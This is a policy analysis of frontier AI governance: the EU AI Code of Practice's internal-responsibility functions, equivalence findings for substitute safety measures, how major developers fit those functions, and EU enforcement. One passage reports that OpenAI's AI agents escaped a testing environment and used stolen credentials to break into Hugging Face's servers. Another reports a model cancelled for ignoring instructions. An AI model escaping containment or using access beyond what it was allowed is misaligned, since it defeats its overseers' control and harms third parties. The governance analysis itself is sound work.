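The UK Corporate Governance Code has provisions on matters such as who may chair a board. A listed company can depart from a provision, but Flockhart, of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out in an article on the official guidance that the Listing Rules require the company to disclose the departure. No authority approves it. Shareholders read the company's explanation and can question the directors, vote against them or sell their shares.

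The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, checks the quality of the explanations. One of its earlier annual reviews found that they often lacked clarity and used a lot of generic wording, according to The Accountant. After studying 100 companies, the FRC (2025) reported that explanations were increasingly clear and specific to the company. The most common departures from the code concerned audit committee membership, whether the chair was independent when appointed, and how long the chair had served, according to GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting*.

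That is encouraging evidence about how well companies write their explanations, but it doesn't show that the alternative arrangements work. A company can clearly explain why its chair has stayed unusually long, and the chair may still be too close to the executives to challenge them.

Comply or explain also relies on readers who would be harmed by bad practices and have the power to change them. Shareholders lose money if a board is badly run, but most of the people an AI-assisted biological attack could kill own no shares in the developer. At Meta, even investors who worry about safety can't outvote the founder. Published explanations would still help outside researchers and regulators, but they are too weak to be the only check on a release.

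### What a finding of equivalence needs

An authority must know a rule's purpose to judge whether a substitute achieves it. In the Cirrus case, the FAA had to work out the purpose of the spin rule. According to its memorandum, officials who revised the rule in 1962 gave no reason for applying it to every single-engine aircraft. The result also depended on how the FAA described the purpose. A parachute could be equivalent if the aim was to protect the people on board, but not if it was to return the aircraft to normal flight, because using the parachute damages or destroys the aircraft.

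AI laws could avoid some of this trouble by stating the purpose of each requirement. Suppose a law requires a board committee to review releases. An outside reviewer might do just as well if the purpose is only to have someone without a stake in the launch examine the evidence, but isn't enough if the law is also meant to make directors legally answerable for the decision. Legislators should settle the purpose when they write the rule, since a developer applying for an exception will prefer the narrower one.

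The law also has to permit substitutes. The FAA left that option out of a rule on fuel tanks and had to amend the rule, according to its *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002). Its space launch rules allow substitutes, but on stricter terms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equivalent level of safety* (2020), a launch company must "clearly and convincingly" show that its alternative is as safe, and it can't substitute anything for certain listed requirements.

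Purpose alone is too vague to decide a case, so the authority needs something to measure. Height lost was a good measure for the parachute because it was directly related to whether the people on board would survive, and it could be measured in feet for both methods of recovery. The authority also needs staff who can see when a measure leaves something out. The FAA's engineers realised that a parachute could pass the height test on an aircraft that was too easy to spin, so they added the stall tests.

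Finally, someone must be able to reverse the decision. The parachute order worked because the FAA knew which aircraft had the faulty part and required their owners to fix it. An authority could also order a developer to restore a required safeguard on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, its developer should have to prove equivalence before release.

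### Judging AI without a long record

The FAA had accident data going back to 1972, and the aircraft it was judging would fly in much the same form for years. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and developers replace their models within months. This makes all three rail routes harder to apply. METR's comparison of safety frameworks showed that few safety practices in AI are common enough to count as a recognised code. A model that has been public for half a year is hardly a proven reference system, although the EU Code allows developers to compare a new model with an accepted one under certain conditions.

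Direct estimation looks more promising, because railways often use it for complex or innovative changes. But the European Commission also says that minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. Estimates for AI would often fail this condition. Suppose a developer estimates the chance that its model will help someone carry out a biological attack. Nobody knows whether the number of people who would try each year is closer to 10 or 100, but assuming 100 makes the estimate about ten times higher if nothing else changes.

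Comply or explain works without an accident record only because nobody has to decide whether the alternative is safe. Of the tests that do end in a finding of equivalence, the CFTC's seems to depend least on past failures. The agency can compare two sets of rules by their requirements, their intended results and who enforces them. Similarly, an AI authority could use the facts that define an independent reviewer to compare two ways of stopping a release, even for a developer that has never had an accident.

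This approach can show that an alternative is as good as the standard arrangement, but not that the standard arrangement is good enough. Financial regulators have seen many firms fail and can adjust their capital rules accordingly, while an AI authority may have to choose its standard arrangement largely on judgement. If that arrangement is weak, every alternative the authority accepts as equivalent could be weak too.

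For technical safeguards, the Cirrus case is a better example to follow because part of the proof was an experiment rather than a count of accidents. An authority could have skilled testers try to get dangerous help from a model, first with the required safeguard and then with the developer's alternative. The test would need many attempts, because even if 300 independent attempts all failed, the success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 similar attempts by real attackers would succeed.

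The comparison with aviation is also limited in an important way, because an AI safeguard, unlike an aircraft's parachute, faces attackers who look for weaknesses and can tell others about them. The authority should therefore repeat the tests after approval, with new testers and new methods. It should also be ready to write a new requirement when a model poses a danger that no existing rule covers. The FAA already does this for aircraft. When its rules don't adequately address a novel feature, there is no suitable rule for the design to be equivalent to, so the FAA issues a "special condition".

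### When the applicant holds the evidence: the Boeing 737 MAX

In each of these systems the applicant supplies much of the evidence, and Boeing's 737 MAX shows how dangerous that can be. The aircraft entered service in 2017, and Congress later investigated it at length. Two crashes killed 346 people before it was grounded in March 2019, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. The dispute was over ordinary certification rather than an equivalence finding, but the FAA relied on the manufacturer's information in the same way.

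Investigators paid close attention to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated wrongly, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a company simulator. Business Jet Traveler, citing the House committee's findings, reported that Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers about this result and that the law didn't require it to.

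Under a programme that Congress had mandated, the FAA delegated part of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, who acted as its representatives. According to AirInsight, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented several cases in which these representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of transparency, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it is not a neutral account, though this does not affect the simulator result.

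Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said of the aircraft that "it was compliant and not safe", as quoted by Good Morning America. American law already had a second test for such cases, since no feature of a certified aircraft may make it unsafe. But officials can apply that test properly only if they know how the feature behaves. With the Cirrus parachute, by contrast, the manufacturer reported the fault and the FAA could act on it.

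An AI authority has to rely on developers for some of its evidence, because they have the models, the usage records and many of the people who understand the models. But it can require a developer to hand over every result relevant to an application, including unfavourable ones, and it can repeat the most important tests itself. Suppose a developer wants to replace a required filter with a team that it says can shut down dangerous accounts within ten minutes. If the team took two hours in a drill, the authority needs to know that before it decides, and it should be able to run an unannounced drill of its own.

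## Who inside a developer must be responsible for safety?

An authority that relies on a developer's own evidence needs to know who in the company produces that evidence, who checks it, and who hears about bad results. Commitment 8 of the EU Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the fullest attempt so far to define these roles for companies with very different structures. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code as a way to comply with the EU AI Act.

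### Four functions and one standard arrangement

Measure 8.1, the core of the commitment, concerns systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A developer must assign four responsibilities:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces these risks.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
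- Support and monitoring means helping the owners with this work and checking how they do it.
- Assurance means telling the board, or "another suitable independent body", whether the company's processes are adequate.

Suppose tests show that a new model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. The head of research, who owns the risk, must get the problem fixed. A risk officer checks that the new safeguards work. Internal auditors check whether the tests followed the company's written method and report to the board. A board committee then asks why the problem wasn't found sooner. Banks have long divided work in much the same way, so that the people who profit from a risk are not the only ones monitoring it.

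The developer must spread these responsibilities across five levels of the organisation: the board in its supervisory role or another suitable independent body, the executives, the operational teams and, if the company has them, internal auditors and external auditors. The Code doesn't fix which level does what, but the allocation has to suit the company's governance structure and complexity. The glossary defines "management body" by its tasks of running the company and supervising the people who run it, so the term fits a German company with two boards as well as an American one with a single board.

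Because these requirements are functional, a company cannot be sure that officials will accept its choices. The Code therefore also describes a specific four-part arrangement. A developer that adopts all four parts, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, can use a lighter version.

| Function | Standard arrangement | Lighter version |
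|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One board member |
| Ownership | The executives who run research, products or other work that creates the risk; they pass duties down to managers | The same |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, with no responsibility for that work | At least one executive, with no stated ban on other duties |
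| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by internal audit or an equivalent, and by outside assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

The standard arrangement makes sense for a large company. If the head of research is responsible for the risk, the research department can't treat safety as another department's problem. But the head of research also wants the model to succeed, so a second executive without that interest has to oversee how that risk is managed.

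The lighter version gives up much of this separation. In the hypothetical 60-person start-up, whose directors are two founders and an investor, the investor could oversee safety, the founder who is chief executive could own the risks, and the other founder could monitor them. All three could then approve the periodic assessment. Everyone filling these functions would gain from an early launch. This seems the wrong place to save money, since a few days of an outside adviser's time cost far less than a serious trial of a model's biological-weapons risk. The words "as appropriate" do give officials some room to demand more from a small company with a dangerous model.

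The standard arrangement varies with a company's size but not with its ownership. Companies may treat it as binding, as Coglianese and Lazer warned they might with official guidance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, offers some evidence of this. Its passage on responsibilities follows the standard arrangement almost phrase by phrase, with brackets for job titles such as "Chief Risk Officer, VP of Safety & Security". One template doesn't show what developers do, and METR added in a November 2025 version that it did not believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels. But a company could fill in the brackets quickly, while one with an unusual structure must be ready to justify its choices to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

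### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The public documents of three developers show how well the functions fit real companies. The entries below are based on the frameworks in force in spring 2026. Anthropic has since updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to version 3.4.

| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Clear: a safety and risk committee of the board | Clear power, doubtful form: the committee belongs to the foundation | Gap: no body named |
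| Ownership | Clear: the chief executive makes the final decision | Fairly clear: the company's leadership decides | Gap: no executive named |
| Support and monitoring | Doubtful: the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves deployments | Doubtful: an advisory group does the work, but leadership can reject its advice | Gap: no executive named |
| Assurance | Partial: outside review of procedure about once a year | Partial: outside audits of security controls | Gap: none described |

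Anthropic can probably satisfy the oversight function through its board committee. It is less clear whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would qualify, because Measure 8.1 explains "suitable independent body" only with the examples of a council or a board. The Trust does have some direct powers over safety. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the Trust must approve decisions that rest partly on how little a model adds to existing risk. Since April 2026, it can also ask for an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026).

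However, these powers apply only occasionally, while under the standard arrangement a company must have made the body responsible for overseeing its risk processes as a whole. The Trust looks independent enough to do this, but Anthropic hasn't clearly given it that responsibility. A standing duty to review the processes, with regular access to test results, would remove most of the doubt.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not to the business's own board. If the business is the party bound by the Code, the committee may have to qualify as a "suitable independent body". Elsewhere, the Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Foundation would fail that test because of its stake in OpenAI.

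However, Measure 8.1 doesn't apply this test to oversight bodies, and it would be unreasonable to exclude a committee that can reverse a launch decision while accepting one that only receives reports. The Code's introduction says to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that reading, OpenAI's committee should count, but OpenAI should have to show how the committee handles the Foundation's interest in the company's success.

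It is doubtful whether either company fills the support and monitoring role as the standard arrangement requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer combines ownership with monitoring by both approving deployments and examining the evidence for them. The post would also fall outside the standard arrangement if its holder ran research or products. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does the work of a monitor, but it only advises executives, which may not be enough because the standard arrangement calls for an executive in the role.

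Google DeepMind's public documents have gaps that may not exist inside the company. Under the Code, a developer's framework must describe how it allocates responsibility, and the developer must notify the AI Office of the framework. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore know who makes up the "appropriate governance function" that approves launches, while researchers and the public don't. Measure 8.1 also doesn't mention parent companies, so it is legally unclear whether a risk committee at the parent counts. Such a committee could supervise the unit well, and the most sensible reading would let it count. The same reading would help xAI, which is inside SpaceX.

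Assurance is the weakest function at all three companies. None of their frameworks mentions an internal audit of safety practice. The companies could still comply with Measure 8.1, because it lists auditors only "if available", but to benefit from the presumption they would need internal audit or something equivalent. An outside audit of security controls isn't equivalent, because it can show that the model's weights are well protected without showing whether anyone tested the model properly.

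### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the developer's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and computing power to the people responsible for safety, in amounts appropriate for the risks. Computing power is on the list because thorough testing uses the same chips that researchers want for the next model and customers need for the current one. If a risk officer has to ask the head of research for chips, the officer depends on the person they are supposed to check.

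Access to information may be the most useful item in Measure 8.2. The safety committee of the hypothetical foundation-controlled company, which saw test results only on request, could pass for oversight under the standard arrangement, but it would fare badly under Measure 8.2 if officials asked when it received each test's results. The Code sets no minimum number of staff or share of computing power. That is reasonable given how much developers differ, but officials will find it difficult to decide what is "appropriate".

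Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, meaning that the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. Some of the signs it lists are vague, such as leaders setting the right tone, but others can be measured. Anonymous surveys can show whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how, and records can show whether staff use the internal reporting channels and what the company does with the reports. The list also includes incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for safety staff, a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

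These are examples of good signs, so a developer that lacks one hasn't necessarily broken the Code. It is also easier to create a reporting channel than a culture in which people use it. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, for example, describes a system for emergencies, a general forum for safety concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy. That is good preparation, but figures on how many people used each channel, and what changed as a result, would be better evidence of such a culture.

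### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how far such signs can help an outsider judge a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on monitoring the company's models.

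Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. In a letter published on 8 October, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three warned in the letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as openly as before. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its plan to permanently host independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

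OpenAI rejected this account, saying a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI added that it tolerates mistakes made in good faith, that safety debates happen there every day, and that it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. It did not publicly describe the information the researchers had mishandled.

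Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a dismissal can frighten colleagues even if the company had good grounds for it. Korbak's public statement in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so, gives some support to OpenAI's description of its culture, at least before October. But the dismissals may have had such an effect because colleagues had just seen such an outspoken researcher lose his job.

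The Code's language on retaliation doesn't clearly cover this case, because it protects people who publish information or give it to the authorities, and METR is a nonprofit evaluator. California's frontier AI law has a similar gap, since it protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. So even if Korbak's account is correct, neither text clearly protects a conversation with an evaluator the company invited. This weakens external assurance, because evaluators often depend on employees to explain test records. A common minimum should protect honest disclosures about risk to an appointed evaluator who has agreed to keep them confidential, while still allowing companies to punish leaks to anyone else.

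An authority could check the effect on colleagues more easily than it could establish why OpenAI fired the three. If 80% of safety staff had said in an anonymous survey in June that they felt free to disagree with management about risk, and only 50% had said so in November, the company would have a problem whatever the investigation had found. If the figure had barely changed, the researchers' fear of a chilling effect would look overstated. Measure 8.3 mentions such surveys only as an example. Requiring companies to run one every year and send the results to the authority would cost them little, whatever their structure.

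### What American laws require

The American texts say far less about who should be responsible. Under California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", and the framework rules say nothing more specific about internal governance. The law doesn't divide the work into functions or require a separate risk officer. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee explains that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

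New York and Illinois use almost the same clause. New York's amending bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a description "in detail", which may produce somewhat fuller answers. The first version of New York's law went further and required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, but the amendment replaced this with a description of internal governance, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

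This approach fits any company, and nobody has to decide whether a trust is a suitable independent body. The description also has legal force, because a large developer in California must comply with its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

But that penalty also gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company writes that its chief risk officer will review the test results before every release, it breaks the law when the officer skips a review. A company that promises review by "appropriate governance bodies" can hardly break its promise, so both companies can comply even though only the first has made anyone responsible. The EU Code reduces this problem by requiring every signatory to fill the same four functions.

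The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The word "empowerment" is valuable because it means auditors must check more than the names on an organisation chart. However, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the act doesn't otherwise define internal controls, so auditors will have to work out how much power senior personnel need. The EU Code's four functions would be a good starting point.

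The federal proposal could eventually resemble the European approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains another short clause on internal governance practices, but it would also direct an official at the Department of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Those regulations would have to address every subject the bill lists, including governance. Licensed outside bodies would then judge whether the largest developers' governance is adequate. Much would depend on whether officials wrote detailed functions into the regulations or merely repeated the clause.

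### Responsibility without power

A company can fill all four functions with people who are unable to change anything. This can happen even under the EU Code, because none of the responsibilities in Commitment 8 includes the power to stop a release. A chief risk officer with no research or product duties avoids one conflict of interest but may be absent when the important decisions are made. If the chief executive sets the officer's pay and can dismiss the officer, the separation may give the officer little independence.

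The Code makes it less likely that a company will appoint a powerless monitor, although a determined company still could. Both the standard arrangement and the lighter version place the monitor among the executives, which makes it harder to give the job to someone junior. Assurance reports go to the supervisory body, so they can reach people able to overrule the executives. The Code also requires resources, and it treats sufficient independence for safety staff as a sign of a healthy culture.

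A developer's decisions are better evidence of who holds power than its job descriptions. The Standard reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. This shows that the company will sometimes give up a launch, but not that safety staff can stop one, because customers would also dislike such a model and the executives may have wanted to cancel it anyway. The informative cases are those in which a monitor objected and the head of research or the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

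Under the Code, developers must keep track of key risk management decisions and give the AI Office this information on request. If a monitor objected to six releases over two years and the company launched all six unchanged, the monitor probably has little influence. A record with no objections is harder to interpret, because the models may have been safe or the monitor may have given up objecting. Officials would then need to interview the monitor without executives present.

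A better minimum would give the person responsible for monitoring the right to hold a release for, say, 14 days while the oversight body examines the objection and records its decision. Anthropic's board committee or OpenAI's foundation committee could do this without changing ownership, and a start-up could give the right to an outside adviser. A two-week delay might be expensive, but it is much less drastic than a permanent veto, and a monitor who used the right carelessly would have to defend that choice to the oversight body. At Meta, where the founder can choose the directors, the monitor should also be able to send the objection straight to the authority.

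## When may a developer replace a required measure with its own?

Meta does not have to divide responsibility for safety as Commitment 8 describes, because it has not signed the EU Code. But it must still obey the EU AI Act. Its Article 55 gives the developer of any model with systemic risk four duties. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattacks.

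Article 55 leaves most of the details open, such as how many tests are enough or where to keep the keys to an encrypted model. A developer can settle these questions by following the Code or by using "alternative adequate means", measures of its own that also satisfy the law. The Code also lets signatories replace certain security measures with their own.

### What signing the Code changes

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a presumption of compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).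 The Code is a temporary tool until those standards exist. A company that adopts the standard arrangement in Measure 8.1 is therefore presumed to have fulfilled that measure, but not to have complied with the Act.

Signing still has practical benefits. The AI Office will focus on whether a signatory follows the Code, and the Commission may treat commitments the company has carried out as a reason to lower a fine. A company that opts out of one of the Code's three chapters loses these benefits for the subjects in that chapter.

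A company that doesn't sign the Code has more to explain. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it is expected to report its measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. Companies must file these reports through a secure platform called EU SEND. The AI Office may also request information and model access more often, because it will know less about how the company works. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will guide its enforcement.

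Suppose a non-signatory uses only its own staff to test whether its models could help with biological weapons. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model do harm, but it doesn't require outsiders to do it. The Code requires qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than an accepted one or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. In its gap analysis, the company would have to acknowledge this difference and show what makes up for it. For example, a second internal team that had no part in building the model could repeat the tests, and the company could send the AI Office all the transcripts.

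A signatory would find this argument harder to make, because the Code has no general clause that lets signatories replace outside evaluation with something else. A developer that refuses to sign has more freedom over its methods but has to prove much more.

### What a signatory may replace

Under a recital on safety innovation in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, if a developer can show equal or better results by other, more efficient means, the new method advances the state of the art and merits consideration for wider adoption. A recital explains the purpose of a text, so a developer probably couldn't rely on this one alone to skip a measure. But it might help get a good substitute into a later version of the Code. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, such as every two years.

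Measure 6.2 of the Code lets signatories replace only security measures, which here means those that protect model weights from theft and unauthorised access or release. Appendix 4 lists 25 security objectives and at least one measure for achieving each. A signatory may use a different measure, perhaps because its computer systems work differently, as long as it achieves the same objective.

Developers need no such permission under the Code for safeguards on a model's behaviour, because the Code only gives examples of these. A developer may use an unusual filter instead of training its model to refuse, but it has to show that the filter is appropriate and holds up when people attack it.

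A signatory that replaces a security measure must justify the substitute in its Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards and is due to the AI Office by the time of release. The signatory doesn't need permission before making the replacement, so the Code is closer to the European railway procedure than to the FAA's.

The justification for a substitute can arrive too late. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can omit the section on security. Officials could therefore learn of a substitute three weeks after release, when the developer may have relied on it for months to protect the unreleased weights. Since nobody can recover stolen weights with any confidence, it would be better to require the justification when the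 developer starts using the substitute.

### An example: where to keep the keys

One objective in Appendix 4 is to prevent unauthorised access to model weights while a developer stores or moves them. The listed measure is encryption with at least 256-bit security and keys kept on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that usually belongs to a single computer.

Suppose an invented developer has copies of a model on 4,000 servers. It wants to keep the same encryption but replace the chips with a central key service, which runs on tamper-resistant machines and decides which servers may decrypt the weights. The developer argues that it could then cut off a suspicious server at once and change every key from one place. To justify the substitute, it would need at least the following evidence:

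- An inventory showing that the service covers every copy of the weights, including backups.
- Technical proof that the master keys can't leave the tamper-resistant machines, and that only servers running approved software can use them.
- Records showing who can change the access rules, and that nobody can do so alone.
- A test in which outside specialists try to obtain a readable copy of the model, first with an ordinary employee's access and then with an administrator's.

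The developer and the AI Office might first disagree over whether this is a substitute. The listed measure calls for encryption "as appropriate", and a lawyer could argue that those words also make the chip optional. If that reading is right, the developer would not be departing from the measure and would not need to justify its choice.

They might also disagree over which design is safer. A chip ties a key to one machine, while a central service is a single target that could expose every copy. But each server holds the whole model, so a thief who can defeat the chips needs to break into only one. If an attacker had a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking into each server in a year, and the chances were independent, the chance of losing the model from at least one of 4,000 servers would be about 4%. The central service would be safer if its total risk, including the risk that someone takes over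 an approved server, were lower than that. Nobody knows either figure well, and the chances aren't independent, because a flaw in one chip probably exists in all the others of the same design.

Whether a replacement is good enough also depends on the attacker. Each signatory must set a Security Goal that names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, and it must consider insiders when doing so. A central service might stop a criminal gang but fail against a government that has recruited an administrator, so the test with an administrator's access should count most. If a cloud company runs the service, its staff are potential insiders too.

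The AI Office could reasonably accept this substitute if the outside specialists failed at both levels of access. Other substitutes would be harder to judge. For example, the Code lists background checks for employees who might gain access to unreleased weights, but a developer in a country that restricts such checks might instead require two people to approve every access. Specialists can test whether one person can get around this rule, but they can't easily test whether two employees would conspire.

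### OpenAI, xAI and Meta

In September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | The whole Code | The Safety and Security chapter | None of it |
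| Shows compliance on safety through | The Code | The Code | Its own adequate means |
| Shows compliance on transparency and copyright through | The Code | Its own adequate means | Its own adequate means |
| To use a different security measure | Justifies it in the Model Report | Justifies it in the Model Report | Shows that its own measures satisfy Article 55 |

xAI has therefore made the same safety promises as OpenAI, but its signature doesn't show that it keeps them. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its practices match the Code, which at least gives outsiders something to check.

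Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it still hadn't a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In July 2026 it signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to PPC Land, but that code is unrelated to Article 55.

Publishing its weights wouldn't free Meta from these duties either. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation and from appointing a European representative, but this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Muse Wonder very probably belongs in that class, since Meta considers it equal to ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Meta released the model in October 2026 without saying whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) overstated the importance of that choice in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the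 AI frontier*, writing that it would decide what Meta owes under the Act. Constantin had described the exemption and its limit a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

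These powers would help more in disputes over substitutes that officials can test on the model itself. If a developer claims that an unusual filter works as well as a common one, officials can attack both and compare the results. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But testing a model doesn't show how well its developer guards the weights, so in the key service example officials would depend mostly on documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. It is unclear whether officials could use this power to check how a company stores a model's weights. A minimum standard that allows security substitutes should let officials make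 that check.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. A developer that used its own measures would have to explain much of the same information. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, and Meta didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked if it was one of them. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had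 signed the Code, so signing doesn't exempt a company from formal questions.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet decided any dispute over whether a developer's own measure was equivalent or adequate. Its powers are only four months old, and the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. A disagreement about key storage could easily end in such a dialogue without other developers hearing of it. A case that isn't settled in a dialogue could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Developers would therefore be wise to keep their evidence for a substitute measure long after they retire the model it protected.

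Signatories can also discuss the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The Commission describes the Taskforce's job only in general terms, as helping to apply the Code coherently, and the Taskforce doesn't seem to have published any position on substitutes. It would be a good place to agree on, for example, the tests a central key service should pass. But the companies would then be helping to define their own obligations, so the AI Office should make the final decision and publish it. Otherwise Meta, which presumably has no seat, could face expectations it had no part in setting and might not know about.

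### Compulsory in practice, or too vague to enforce?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company refused to sign the Code because it contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Outside evaluation is a plausible example, since Article 55 doesn't expressly require it. If the AI Office treats every gap between Meta's practices and the Code as a failing, Meta will in effect have to follow rules that no legislature passed.

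Some official language supports this worry. A Commission spokesperson called the Code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and warned that companies using other means risk more scrutiny (The Brussels Times, *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that the AI Office expects companies to sign the Code or comply with "its three chapters another way". Developers would then be judged against the Code instead of the Act, though the wording is Mätzler's, not the AI Office's. Google signed despite writing in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it feared the Act and the Code would slow AI development and deployment in Europe. It may well have decided that refusing would be worse.

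But Meta has refused to sign the Code for more than a year and has kept releasing models, so a rich company can stay out. The pressure to sign is probably greatest on small developers. If the invented start-up with 60 employees didn't sign, it would struggle to compare its practices with all ten of the Code's safety commitments and then answer extra requests from officials. If it signs, it gets the Code's lighter terms for small companies, so it may have little real choice.

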